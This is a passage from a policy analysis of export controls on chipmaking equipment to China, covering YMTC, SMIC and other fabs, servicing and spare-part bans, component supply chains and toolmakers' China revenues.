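Lam's results show that the ban stopped orders. Its chief financial officer, Douglas Bettinger, said that a Chinese NAND customer, perhaps Lam's largest, had been strong in 2022 and "went away in '23". He did not name the customer, but YMTC was the only Chinese company making NAND.

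YMTC's parent company lost 19.2 billion yuan in 2023, according to Caijing's *长存控股闯关IPO*, an article about the company's plan to list on the Shanghai stock exchange. The whole memory industry was in a slump, and 11.4 billion yuan of the loss, or about 59%, came from writing down unsold inventory, so the timing alone doesn't show that the ban caused the loss.

YMTC's recovery is just as hard to interpret, because the AI boom had raised memory prices everywhere. The company made a profit of 6.8 billion yuan in 2024, 14.2 billion in 2025 and 33.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its average NAND price that quarter was 173% above the 2025 average. At 2025 prices, its quarterly revenue of 47.0 billion yuan would have been 17.2 billion, only 9% more than in an average quarter of 2025. The record profits are therefore poor evidence that YMTC had solved its equipment problem.

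YMTC ranked third in the world in the second quarter of 2026, with 14% of NAND shipments, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). Its shipments had grown 22% in a year. Its share was just over 10% in early 2025, so it was gaining on competitors that could buy any machine they wanted.

In November 2023, Fuller wrote that China's progress in NAND would stall if the restrictions on YMTC held, even though lithography was not the main obstacle. YMTC instead released a new generation of its technology in 2024 and kept growing.

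YMTC could draw on machines it already owned, new machines from Japan and other allied countries, and Chinese machines, but it does not publish the proportions. McGuire cites a congressional investigation that found YMTC was among the 30 largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker in 2022–2024. That period includes the nine months before the October 2022 rules, so the finding does not show how much equipment YMTC could buy afterwards.

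YMTC's chip design may also have helped. The company makes its chips in sections and bonds wafers together, a method it calls Xtacking, which it says gets around the usual obstacles to adding layers. If shorter sections need shallower holes, YMTC may have avoided some of the most difficult etching, though it would have needed extra bonding steps.

### The third fab in Wuhan

YMTC's new fab is a harder test because the company has had to equip it since the cut-off. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* relays a Reuters report, based on three anonymous sources, that more than half of the fab's equipment is Chinese. The fab should open in late 2026 and reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027 and eventually 100,000. YMTC's first two fabs have a combined capacity of 200,000 wafers a month, and the company wants to build two more after the third.

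According to DIGITIMES, the Chinese equipment includes tools for stacking the layers of the chip. Tom's Hardware infers from the 50% figure that YMTC must also be using Chinese machines for etching, polishing, cleaning and measurement, since its scanners are still imported. The figure may count machines rather than spending.

Even so, the change since 2021 is large, though not all of it is a reaction to the ban. In Fuller's data for the first ten months of 2022, AMEC and NAURA already supplied 38% of the etch equipment bought by Hua Hong, which could still order from Lam. At GTA, a state-controlled company that makes simpler chips, Chinese suppliers' share was 87%. Chinese chipmakers were switching to local etchers before they had to, at least for mature chips, and Beijing has since pushed them harder. YMTC is unusual because it is switching at an advanced plant, where Chinese tools used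 to be weakest.

AMEC went further in a September 2023 marketing presentation, claiming that once customers had verified its machines, it could supply 90% of the etch equipment a Chinese NAND maker needed. Fuller identifies the NAND maker as YMTC. In July 2025, NewMaxx reposted a DIGITIMES report that YMTC would begin trials of a line with only Chinese tools later that year (*YMTC to pilot fully China-made NAND line in 2025*). Both were plans, and neither shows that the machines work at a good yield.

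AMEC also registered a subsidiary in Wuhan, close to its customer, in July and expects to start operations there early next year, according to TrendForce. Having engineers nearby should give AMEC quicker feedback from a working fab.

The first useful evidence will be the new fab's yield in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC's two further fabs depend on it. The yield may be hard to interpret, though, because YMTC plans to use part of the fab, perhaps half, for DRAM. Poor yields could come from the Chinese tools or from the company's inexperience with DRAM.

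YMTC's parent company warns in its prospectus that trade restrictions could disrupt purchases of important machines and spare parts. But it ranks geopolitical friction third among its special risks, behind the need for constant investment and the danger of falling prices. It plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan from its share sale on upgrading existing production lines. Those upgrades will need new equipment, so the tools it bought before 2022 will protect it less with each generation of chips.

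### SMIC: a restricted fab among unrestricted ones

SMIC is the most successful of the three listed companies at making advanced chips, but it is the least clear test of what losing American tools does to a chipmaker. It was already producing 14 nm chips in 2019, which McGuire describes as two generations behind the leaders. After Washington listed it in December 2020, suppliers could still get licences to sell to its many older fabs.

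According to Fuller, SMIC equipped its advanced fab in Shanghai by ordering machines ostensibly for its older plants, even when only the advanced fab could plausibly have used them. Outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the same fab.

Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an enclosed bridge, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One building was on the Entity List. The operator of the other said it made only mature chips and could import most foreign tools. A wafer could in principle leave the listed building for a difficult etch next door and return, without anyone moving a machine. The researchers could not observe which wafers crossed the bridge, but they argue that officials should treat the two buildings as one fab.

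In 2023 SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips, five years after TSMC, and it has since improved the process, all without EUV.

Fuller wrote in 2023 that strict licensing, together with machines wearing out for lack of servicing, could eventually push SMIC back from 7 nm to 14 nm. Two years later this had not happened. One explanation is that companies in allied countries replaced American suppliers. McGuire says SMIC South, the company's most advanced fab, was completely cut off from American technology but still received allied tools and maintenance. Another explanation is that SMIC never really lost access to American tools, because it could obtain them through its other sites.

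If Japanese machines replaced American ones, the United States needs Japan's help to make its etch and deposition controls work. If American machines kept arriving, the controls failed because officials enforced them badly, and SMIC's progress is weak evidence of whether it could manage without Lam or Applied Materials. Both probably contributed. Fuller thought in 2023 that SMIC's 7 nm process depended heavily on American products from unofficial channels, which favours the second explanation for the early years.

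SMIC appears to still rely on foreign etchers at 7 nm. Tom's Hardware reports that NAURA was testing its etch tools on SMIC's 7 nm line in 2026, after putting them to use at 14 nm. If NAURA was still testing its tools, other machines must have been doing the production etching at 7 nm.

The controls may also have slowed SMIC without stopping it. McGuire calculates that the gap between China and the leading chipmakers widened from two generations in 2019 to three in 2025, and to five for chips that China can make without capacity limits. But SMIC lacked EUV throughout, which could explain the whole change.

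### Cutting off a plant early

The table compares the four companies. "Allied participation" covers both government controls and decisions by foreign companies to leave.

| Company | Plant at the cut-off | What the United States withheld | Allied participation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | Pilot line, 5,000 wafers a month | All American tools, parts and engineers, October 2018 | ASML and UMC left; some managers sought Japanese and Korean tools | Makes older DRAM; 60,000-wafer phase awaiting equipment |
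| SMIC | Established, with 14 nm production and many older fabs | Tools only for 10 nm and below from December 2020; much broader from October 2022 | EUV blocked; many other allied tools and servicing still available | Makes 7 nm-class chips |
| YMTC | Established maker of advanced NAND | Nearly all American tools and engineers, from October 2022 | Limits on certain advanced tools from 2023 | Third in the world by NAND shipments; third fab over half Chinese by reported tool share |
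| CXMT | Growing DRAM maker | Partial limits from October 2022, eased in 2023 | EUV blocked; limits on certain advanced tools from 2023 | Fourth in the world in DRAM; no high-bandwidth memory in volume |

Jinhua, the youngest plant, suffered most. Its pilot line had a twelfth of the plant's planned output, so the company still had to buy most of its machines, and it was still learning how to use them. YMTC had several years' worth of recipes, trained staff and working equipment, so it could replace machines one step at a time.

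But the age of its plant was not the only difference between Jinhua and the others. In 2018 Jinhua had far fewer Chinese alternatives to American tools, because China's main gains in etching equipment came later. YMTC might also have struggled if it had been added to the Entity List in 2018, and a new DRAM company cut off today could buy many of its etchers from AMEC or NAURA.

Jinhua also had less warning. Applied Materials was still shipping it components in September 2018, about six weeks before the ban, whereas SMIC had almost two years between its listing and the much broader rules of October 2022. Every Chinese chipmaker could see what happened to Jinhua and had reason to buy early. Fuller describes a surge of orders in the third quarter of 2023, partly to get ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls.

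This suggests that a government considering new controls should act before a company has equipped its plant and before it expects to lose its suppliers. Announcing a control in advance or tightening it gradually gives the buyer time to stockpile. Negotiating with allies to prevent backfilling can also give the buyer that time.

A government that bans sales early also has less information about the company it is targeting. When Washington listed Jinhua, nobody knew whether the company would become an important DRAM producer, and many new chipmakers fail even without export controls. Waiting until a company has proved itself reduces the risk of banning sales to the wrong customer, but by then it may own most of the machines it needs.

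### What the four cases cannot separate

Four companies are too few for a statistical comparison, and their histories are not independent. Citrini Research claims that Beijing is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with Jinhua, Swaysure (a Huawei affiliate) and XMC (a YMTC subsidiary). If so, Jinhua's revival depends partly on what CXMT learned while using American equipment, and leaving one company off the Entity List can weaken the controls on the others.

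State money hides much of the damage that export controls might do. YMTC's parent company made a total net profit of just 1.8 billion yuan in 2023–2025 but spent 96.4 billion yuan on plants, equipment and other long-term assets from 2023 to March 2026. Its main shareholders trace back to the Hubei and Wuhan governments and the national chip fund. Private investors might have refused to fund such a large expansion under an American ban. YMTC's growth is therefore evidence of what a Chinese chipmaker can do with public support, but it does not measure how much the ban raised the company's costs.

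The production figures are uncertain too. In 2025, TrendForce cited an estimate of nearly 130,000 wafers a month for YMTC. By April 2026, Reuters was reporting a capacity of 200,000, more than half as much again, although shipments in the second quarter were only 22% higher than a year earlier. One figure may be the number of wafers YMTC was processing, and the other may be the most its buildings could hold. None of the four companies publishes yields for its advanced chips or says which supplier's machine performs each step.

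No case shows the effect of losing non-lithography tools alone, which is the most important limit on comparing them with lithography as a lever. ASML left Jinhua along with the American suppliers. SMIC and CXMT had no access to EUV, so a shortage of etch or deposition equipment was never their only constraint. YMTC comes closest, because NAND can be made with older immersion scanners and the company's main loss was in etching, deposition and inspection equipment. But Tokyo Electron, which had supplied 18% of YMTC's etchers in 2021, did not have to stop all sales to the company.

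YMTC's growth is therefore good evidence that an American ban alone could not stop an established NAND maker. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a ban that Japan and the Netherlands also enforced. The MATCH Act might produce such a ban, but it would also restrict YMTC's supply of scanners. It would then be hard to tell which missing machines had hurt the company.

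## Servicing, spare parts and components

American toolmakers stopped servicing machines in China's advanced fabs after the October 2022 rules, and those fabs are still making chips. McGuire testified that Dutch and Japanese companies went on servicing theirs, including at SMIC and Huawei sites. American officials have wanted them to stop since at least 2024. How much a halt would hurt the fabs depends on the machine. Etchers wear out faster than scanners, but many companies can make parts for them, while few people outside ASML and its suppliers know how to repair a scanner.

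### What wears out

The plasma in an etcher removes film from the wafer but also erodes nearby parts, especially the edge ring, a collar that keeps the plasma even at the wafer's rim. As the ring wears down, ions near the rim strike the wafer at an angle, so the holes etched there tilt. The electrostatic chuck that holds the wafer lasts longer, but heating, cooling and cleaning eventually roughen or crack its ceramic surface.

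Deposition coats the chamber walls as well as the wafer. If the coating on the walls grows too thick, it flakes onto wafers. The machine cleans the walls with a reactive gas, which slowly corrodes the heater and the showerhead, the perforated plate that spreads the incoming gas. Unused deposition gas turns to powder in the pipes and clogs the pumps.

Gas valves are the most heavily used parts in atomic layer deposition. At a tenth of a nanometre per cycle, a 10 nm film takes 100 cycles. A chamber that coats ten wafers an hour opens each gas valve 1,000 times an hour, or 8.8 million times a year. A valve good for 20 million openings would last a little over two years, but it could spoil films well before it failed if it began to close late.

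Inspection tools age more slowly, but their lamps and lasers fade, and the electron sources in electron-beam machines burn out. Loss of calibration is harder to notice, because a tool that has drifted by a quarter of a nanometre still produces plausible numbers. Engineers therefore have to compare it regularly with a trusted reference.

In an immersion scanner, the laser needs the most maintenance. It makes light by sending thousands of electrical pulses a second through a gas, and each pulse wears the electrodes slightly. The wafer table and the fittings that hold moving water under the lens also wear. The main lens should last for many years, but a fab that damaged one would have trouble finding anyone except Zeiss to replace it.

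The intervals below are rough, because they depend on the process and on how hard the fab runs the machine.

| Machine | Main wearing parts | Rough lifetime | Sources other than the toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma etcher | Edge rings, electrodes, liners, seals | Weeks to months | Independent parts makers in South Korea, Japan and China |
| Plasma etcher | Electrostatic chuck | A few years | Ceramics companies, mostly Japanese; repair shops |
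| Deposition chamber | Showerheads, heaters, valves, pumps | Months to years | Independent parts makers; competing valve and pump makers |
| Inspection tool | Lamps, lasers, electron sources | A year or more | Some specialist suppliers; few for calibration and software |
| Immersion scanner | Laser discharge chamber, laser optics, water fittings | About a year or more for the discharge chamber | Gigaphoton of Japan for lasers; very few for the rest |

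### Calibration, process support and software

Replacing a part in an etch chamber is often easier than preparing the chamber for production again. Engineers have to restore the vacuum, run dummy wafers until conditions inside settle, and check the etch rate and the number of stray particles. A fab's own technicians can do most of this. They need the toolmaker more when developing a new process or diagnosing an unusual fault, which its engineers may have seen in other fabs. Losing that help might not reduce output for months, but the next generation of chips would take longer to reach a good yield.

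Toolmakers earn a lot from servicing and spare parts. In their 2024 financial years, service and related sales made up about $6.0 billion of Lam Research's $14.9 billion revenue, or 40%, according to its annual report. The share was a little under a quarter at ASML, Applied Materials and KLA. These categories include upgrades and, at Lam, refurbished older machines, so they overstate sales of parts and repairs. Still, Lam's higher share fits the rapid wear inside etchers, which also creates a large market for anyone who can copy the parts.

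Software gives the maker another kind of control, especially over scanners. Graphien explained in 2023 that ASML could meet a limit on overlay accuracy by shipping its usual hardware with software that throttled performance, then restore the accuracy later if the rules changed. Software can also limit the effective size of the lens, and therefore how fine a pattern the scanner can print.

Such a lock can be broken. According to the American Enterprise Institute report on lithography, the US rule of December 2024 restricted software that could "jailbreak" scanners for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines. ASML is allowed to carry out basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that would substantially improve performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's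 older DUV tools*. Current policy therefore tries to prevent the scanners from being improved while letting ASML keep them working.

### A fleet of 1,000 etch chambers

To see why some missing parts matter more than others, suppose a Chinese chipmaker has 1,000 identical etch chambers and all foreign deliveries stop on the same day. Every number in the next table is an illustrative assumption.

| Part | Lifetime | Used per month | Stock | Stock lasts |
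|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-ring sets | 2 months | 500 | 3,000 | 6 months |
| Electrostatic chucks | 24 months | 42 | 500 | 12 months |
| Radio-frequency generators | 60 months | 17 | 200 | 12 months |

Each chamber needs one of each. The example also assumes that every part lasts exactly its stated lifetime, that the ages of the installed parts are evenly spread, and that engineers can move working parts out of stopped chambers. Once the stock of a part has gone, the share of chambers that still have a working one is

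share running = 1 − (months since the stock ran out ÷ lifetime of the part in months).

The scarcest part sets the output of the whole fleet. The results depend on what Chinese suppliers can make for themselves.

| Months after deliveries stop | No local parts | Local edge rings | Local edge rings and chucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
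| 18 | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| 24 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 36 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

A shortage of edge rings would stop the fleet first, but they are also the easiest of the three parts to copy. If a Chinese company can supply them, the chipmaker has a year before output begins to fall and two years before it halves. Stocking another 500 chucks would slow the fall, leaving 80% of the chambers running after two years instead of 50%, but output would still begin to fall after a year because the stock of generators also runs out then. An export ban on parts therefore works slowly against a buyer that has prepared, and it gives local suppliers time to learn to make the more difficult parts.

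The copies can wear out faster than the originals and still be usable. Suppose a local ring lasts one month instead of two, and each change takes the chamber out of use for a day. Time lost to ring changes would rise from 1.6% to 3.2%, which most fabs could tolerate. A ring that shed particles would be much worse. If it raised the density of fatal defects from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre, the yield of a 6-square-centimetre AI processor would fall from 55% to 30%, and the fab would have little more than half as many chips to sell, even with every chamber running.

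Output could also fall faster than the table suggests. A wafer has to pass through every step, so a shortage of one kind of etcher can hold up a line even if all the other machines work, unless the fab has spare capacity at that step.

### Fabs that have already lost their toolmakers

American companies' withdrawal provides a real but imperfect test. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, referred to it in November 2026 at an event held by the news site Semafor. According to *光刻机巨头*, published by the Chinese site 观察者网 (2026), he said that some of ASML's peers had stopped servicing machines and that the fabs using them were still operating normally. He said that if ASML left too, someone else would immediately start servicing its scanners under another brand, and ASML would no longer know what condition they were in.

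Fouquet has a commercial reason to oppose a servicing ban, and he did not name the peers or the fabs. But his account matches what happened at YMTC and SMIC, which lost American service in 2022 and kept growing. It does not show how much yield they lost, how many parts they obtained through unofficial channels or how much Japanese engineers helped them. Etchers are also a poor guide to scanners, because a fab can learn to maintain a machine with replaceable parts more easily than one that depends on nearly perfect optics.

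American officials made a similar distinction when they asked allies to stop servicing chipmaking equipment in China. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that the Biden administration was pressing the Dutch government to end servicing of sensitive tools sold before its own controls took effect. The Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Export Control Effects by Pressuring the Netherlands and Japan* reported that Alan Estevez, then in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, told reporters the request did not cover less critical equipment that Chinese companies could repair themselves. Estevez apparently accepted that withdrawing service from some machines would cost allied companies money with little effect on China.

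### Would immersion scanners fail within a year?

The most specific forecast of a servicing ban's effect on scanners is in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper asserts that cutting off regular maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion fleet "in just a year". Its only support is one unnamed expert's claim that ASML has to maintain its machines about every six months. On that schedule, a scanner would miss two visits in a year.

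CNAS doesn't explain what happens to a scanner that misses a visit, or how much degradation it would consider significant. The American Enterprise Institute report gives the same six-month interval, but a service interval doesn't show how soon a scanner would fail without servicing. McGuire went further than CNAS in one respect, testifying that China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running at all without ASML, but he gave no timescale.

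Graphien's description of the machines suggests a slower decline. ASML's immersion scanners are available for use more than 97% of the time and can run for months without intervention. Serious breakdowns are rare, but when one happens, ASML sends a large team within hours. Under a servicing ban, most scanners might therefore run normally at first, while a few broke down and stayed out of service.

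The fabs' stocks of spare parts, which CNAS doesn't estimate, could matter more than the interval between visits. Suppose each of the roughly 343 scanners in China uses up one laser discharge chamber a year. With six months' supply, about 170 chambers, the whole fleet could run for six months, but only half would be running after a year and none after 18 months. With a year's supply, the whole fleet could still be running a year after the ban. The one-year estimate is therefore plausible if stocks are small and Chinese companies can't make or rebuild the laser parts, but the published evidence establishes neither condition.

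Lasers are another reason a servicing ban would need more than Dutch cooperation. ASML's laser subsidiary, Cymer, is in California, so Washington may be able to restrict those parts under US law. The American Enterprise Institute report proposes using the foreign direct product rule to keep American components and software out of ASML's service work if diplomacy fails. But Gigaphoton, the other main supplier, is Japanese, and its lasers can also work with ASML scanners.

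Even a large loss of scanners might not reduce China's output of AI chips much. About 298 of the scanners can make 7 nm chips. If half of those failed, the remaining 149 could in theory process three to four million 7 nm wafers a year (calculated as before), compared with the 160,000 estimated for Huawei. Beijing could reserve the working scanners for AI chips and leave makers of ordinary chips and memory with the shortage.

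Accuracy may be the greater weakness. A fab that aligns its 7 nm exposures by sending each wafer back to the same scanner needs that scanner to be available. Graphien argues that the method is practical because ASML's machines rarely break down and its engineers repair them quickly. If availability fell from 97% to 80%, the scanner would be out of service for one returning wafer in five, instead of about one in 33. The fab would then have to delay the wafer or accept the larger alignment error from using another machine. Lower availability could therefore harm the production of advanced chips long before the scanners became useless for 28 nm.

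CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or servicing would also degrade production at the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. With memory prices up about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, some of the cost would fall on buyers outside China, including European data centres.

### What China could learn from an abandoned fleet

ASML's engineers help Chinese fabs, but their presence also helps the company protect its knowledge. In November 2026, @lithos_graphein, apparently the same engineer as Graphien, made this the main objection to a servicing ban. The MATCH Act would restrict ASML's servicing, spare parts and software support. The engineer thinks this would leave Shanghai Aishengna free to service about 350 scanners, worth more than $25 billion, and copy them part by part.

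The engineer considers the machines' data even more valuable. Each scanner produces a stream of measurements of its own behaviour, which fabs can't see and ASML uses to improve its designs. A Chinese company that took over the servicing could get this data and learn how to build a comparable scanner. The engineer calls that outcome an irreversible catastrophe for Washington and thinks the United States can wait, because the chips China can make with its present scanners will become obsolete.

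Part of this argument is persuasive. A fab that dismantles a scanner today may lose ASML's help with all the others, but after a ban it would have much less to lose. A company that services hundreds of scanners would also see many more faults than one that studies a single machine in a laboratory.

But Chinese companies have had ASML scanners to examine for years, and having the hardware has not been enough to copy them. TrendForce relays an unconfirmed report that one attempt to reverse-engineer an ASML machine ended in a mishap. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, attributes much of the knowledge needed to make a scanner reliable to decades of testing, failures and dealings with suppliers. Service data would supply some of that experience, but not the lenses or a network of companies able to make them. The engineer also stresses that lithography has no shortcuts, which is hard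 to reconcile with the claim that one data stream would remove China's main obstacle.

CNAS expects the opposite effect on Chinese scanner makers, because China has a limited number of first-rate lithography engineers, and they would have less time to develop new machines if they had to keep ASML's running. Chiu likewise argues that continued American and allied servicing speeds China's progress on its own immersion tools. Both sides may be right at different times. In the first year or two, emergency repairs would probably take engineers away from new designs. Later, the same engineers would know far more about how a good scanner behaves in a fab.

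A servicing ban therefore causes disruption early but increases the risk of competition later. It makes most sense to people who believe the next few years of AI development will be decisive. The United States has already accepted this tradeoff for etchers, and Chinese companies now sell both the parts and the machines.

### Components inside Chinese tools

A Chinese etcher can contain a Japanese chuck and a Swiss valve. Export controls on components target this dependence, which continues after the sale because these parts eventually need replacing. If each of the 8,800 chambers AMEC had installed by June 2026 needed a new radio-frequency generator every five years, replacements alone would require 1,760 generators a year.

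| Component | What makes it difficult | Leading foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency generator | Steady, rapidly pulsed power as the plasma changes | MKS, Advanced Energy (US); Daihen (Japan) |
| Matching network | Readjusting in a fraction of a second | MKS, Advanced Energy (US); Comet (Switzerland) |
| Electrostatic chuck | Even grip and temperature in a ceramic that resists plasma | Shinko Electric, NGK, Kyocera (Japan) |
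| Vacuum valve | Sealing many times without shedding particles | VAT (Switzerland) |
| Dry vacuum pump | Long running on corrosive gas and powder | Edwards (Britain); Ebara (Japan); Pfeiffer (Germany) |

The matching network is a good example of a small part that an etcher can't do without. Generators normally expect a load with a resistance of 50 ohms, but a plasma's is often much lower. If the load is purely resistive, the share of power that bounces back is

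share reflected = ((R − 50) ÷ (R + 50))²,

where R is the resistance of the plasma in ohms. At 2 ohms, about 85% of the power returns to the generator instead of heating the plasma. The network cancels the mismatch and has to keep doing so as the gas, pressure and power change. If it responds slowly, the etch will vary from wafer to wafer even though the generator is working properly.

McGuire describes the United States and Japan as the two largest suppliers of component systems. The Entity List keeps American components from most major Chinese toolmakers, but allied companies can still supply them. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing components from several vendors, so a Chinese company that loses an American generator may be able to fit a Japanese one. McGuire says purchases from allied companies have significantly weakened the American controls.

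Sales figures support him. In 2025, the first full year after Washington listed the toolmakers, Chinese suppliers' sales grew by more than a third in each of etch, deposition and process control, according to the Bernstein estimates cited earlier. The suppliers may have relied on stockpiles, components from allied countries or Chinese components, and the figures don't show which. But American component controls alone evidently did not stop Chinese toolmakers from expanding.

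A component ban that all the supplier countries enforced would be a much more serious threat. For ordinary etchers, which Chinese companies already sell in volume, it would probably be a stronger lever than a ban on foreign machines. Customers who can't buy from Lam can turn to AMEC, but a ban on generators and chucks would limit how many machines AMEC could build. The difference is smaller for tools that China can't yet make, such as the most advanced bright-field inspection machines, because withholding the finished tool already works.

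The American Enterprise Institute report acknowledges that China could buy restricted scanner parts through other countries and assemble them at home, but it gives priority to controls on whole machines because scanners are so difficult to assemble. Assembly is not a similar obstacle for etchers, because AMEC and NAURA already assemble them well. Component controls could still slow the production of Chinese scanners, which rely partly on Japanese parts.

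Enforcement is the main weakness of component controls. Customs officers can recognise a scanner that fills several lorries more easily than a chuck in a small crate. Many pumps, valves and generators are also used to make solar panels, displays and industrial coatings, so a countrywide ban would affect many ordinary factories. An end-user control would spare those factories, but buyers could still evade it through front companies.

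A component ban would also need the cooperation of more governments than a ban on finished tools. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of the advanced finished tools, but a component ban would also need Switzerland for valves and matching networks, and Britain and Germany for pumps. If one country refused, its companies could supply the parts that the others withheld. Interchangeable parts make foreign suppliers easier to replace, and they also give Chinese suppliers an opening, because a new supplier can start with one component in one machine instead of designing a complete etcher.

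### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Some of the largest users of American tools in China are foreign-owned. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) reports that the Korean-owned plants rely heavily on etchers from Applied Materials and Lam.

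In 2023 the US government gave the two Korean companies' plants a standing authorisation to import certain controlled American equipment without individual licences. It revoked the authorisation in 2025, then granted an annual licence for 2026. TSMC's Nanjing plant also received an annual licence. When BIS announced the revocation, it said it intended to license what existing plants needed to operate, but not expansion or technology upgrades.

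That policy assumes the plants need a continuing supply of American goods even if they never expand. An annual licence also lets Washington adjust the pressure by refusing to renew it or leaving out particular goods, without passing a law or persuading an ally. The companies have to plan factories that run for decades, even though their permission must be renewed every year.

According to Reuters' sources, Samsung and SK Hynix worry that future rules could cover the servicing, repair and replacement of Western machines they already own, and are keeping Chinese suppliers in reserve mainly to maintain and upgrade existing lines. This is better evidence than the licences that chipmakers depend on Western suppliers after the sale, because the licences also cover new equipment. But the sources are anonymous, and Samsung denied having tested or considered testing AMEC equipment for its Chinese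 plant. SK Hynix declined to comment.

By contrast, Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, wrote that the same companies were gradually replacing some Chinese-made tools with Korean, American and other machines, also to prepare for tighter American rules. Both reports could be true if they describe different plants. A Chinese etcher would help a factory in Xi'an that had lost access to Lam, but it could become a liability in South Korea if Washington penalised companies for using Chinese equipment. McGuire has proposed a similar measure, a rule that no fab anywhere could use both American and Chinese tools.

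The Korean companies depend on American suppliers partly for legal reasons. YMTC kept operating without American service, and Samsung's engineers could presumably learn to do the same. But Samsung and SK Hynix need their American suppliers for factories around the world, and could lose them by buying restricted parts through unofficial channels. YMTC no longer faced that risk because its American suppliers had already cut it off. A control on parts can therefore put more pressure on a foreign company that obeys American rules than on the Chinese chipmakers it is meant to restrain.

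Switching to AMEC would also mean relying on a new company for repairs, and Reuters lists smaller service networks among the obstacles facing Chinese toolmakers.

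## Company accounts and trade records

Foreign toolmakers earned a larger share of their revenue in China two years after the October 2022 rules than before them. The table shows China's share of total revenue at the five largest companies, by financial year. Tokyo Electron's figures are approximate.

| Company | Year ends | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | October | 33% | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
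| Lam Research | June | 35% | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | June | 26% | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | March | 29% | 28% | 24% | 44% | 42% |
| ASML | December | 15% | 14% | 26% | 36% | 24% (first quarter) |

The last two ASML figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan congressional body that studies competition with China. In an October 2025 report, the committee found that the five companies together earned $38 billion from China in 2024, or 39% of their revenue. That was 66% more than in 2022, when they earned about $23 billion there, or 25% of their revenue.

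The controls hurt at first. China's share of Lam's revenue fell to 26% in the year to June 2023, when Lam lost its large Chinese NAND customer, then jumped a year later. By 2025 China's share had fallen again at the three American companies, but it remained above its 2023 level.

Lam's figures are the most recent. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that China supplied 26% of Lam's revenue in the June 2026 quarter and 35%, or $2.89 billion, in the September quarter. In the September 2025 quarter, China's share was 43%, but total revenue was only about $5.3 billion, so sales to China were about $2.3 billion. Those sales therefore grew by about 25% over the year, but their share of revenue fell because Lam's sales elsewhere grew much faster.

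### Why China bought more

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024) gives stockpiling as the most likely explanation. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter rules and bought early. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon, because they were struggling to "digest" the machines and spare parts they already had. Some of those machines were probably still waiting for installation, so a later ban would not have stopped the fabs from using them.

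Toolmakers also told the Select Committee that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. Part of the surge in shipments to China was therefore equipment that Chinese customers had ordered before the October 2022 rules or soon after them.

China's share of Lam's sales also rose partly because sales elsewhere fell. The committee's figures imply that Lam's Chinese sales grew from about $4.4 billion in its 2023 financial year to $6.3 billion in its 2024 financial year, while its sales elsewhere fell by a third. If sales elsewhere had held steady, China's share would have reached about 33% instead of 42%.

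China was also building many fabs for older chips, and most of the equipment for them remained legal to sell. CSIS argues that the controls encouraged this construction by keeping Chinese companies away from advanced production. Chipmakers in other countries were wary of investing in older nodes because they feared Chinese overcapacity, so China bought much of the equipment for those nodes.

Some companies bought equipment before Washington restricted them. Lam earned 59% of its Chinese revenue in 2024 from companies that were under some American restriction by February 2025, but only 7% from companies already restricted when they bought, a difference of about $3.3 billion. The committee suggests that Lam may have replaced sales to listed fabs with sales to newer ones doing the same work, such as SwaySure, PST and SiEn. These three have links to Huawei, and Washington added them to the Entity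 List in December 2024.

That is only part of the explanation, because the committee defines "restricted" broadly. It includes companies that the Defense Department has labelled Chinese military companies, a label that does not itself ban equipment sales. CXMT received the label in January 2025, so the $3.3 billion probably includes sales for CXMT's own expansion, which did not replace orders from anyone else.

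### What the Select Committee could see

The committee's evidence is unusually good because it includes sales by customer, which companies don't normally publish. Over 11 months, the committee obtained data from all five toolmakers for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. It showed each company the findings about that company and invited a response. But it assumed that the companies' numbers were accurate, and it did not publish the underlying documents. Applied's data also covered fewer restricted customers than the other companies' data, so the committee left Applied out of some comparisons.

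State-owned companies provided 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, or about $26 billion. The committee counted a company as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately held at least 50.1% of it. The share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue that came from these customers had more than doubled in two years. Because these customers have so much public money behind them, they can stockpile machines that a private company would have to justify to its investors.

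Eight companies were among every toolmaker's 30 largest Chinese customers in 2022–2024. Five are now under American restrictions: SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, SwaySure, PST and SiEn. The committee stressed that it was not accusing any toolmaker of breaking the law.

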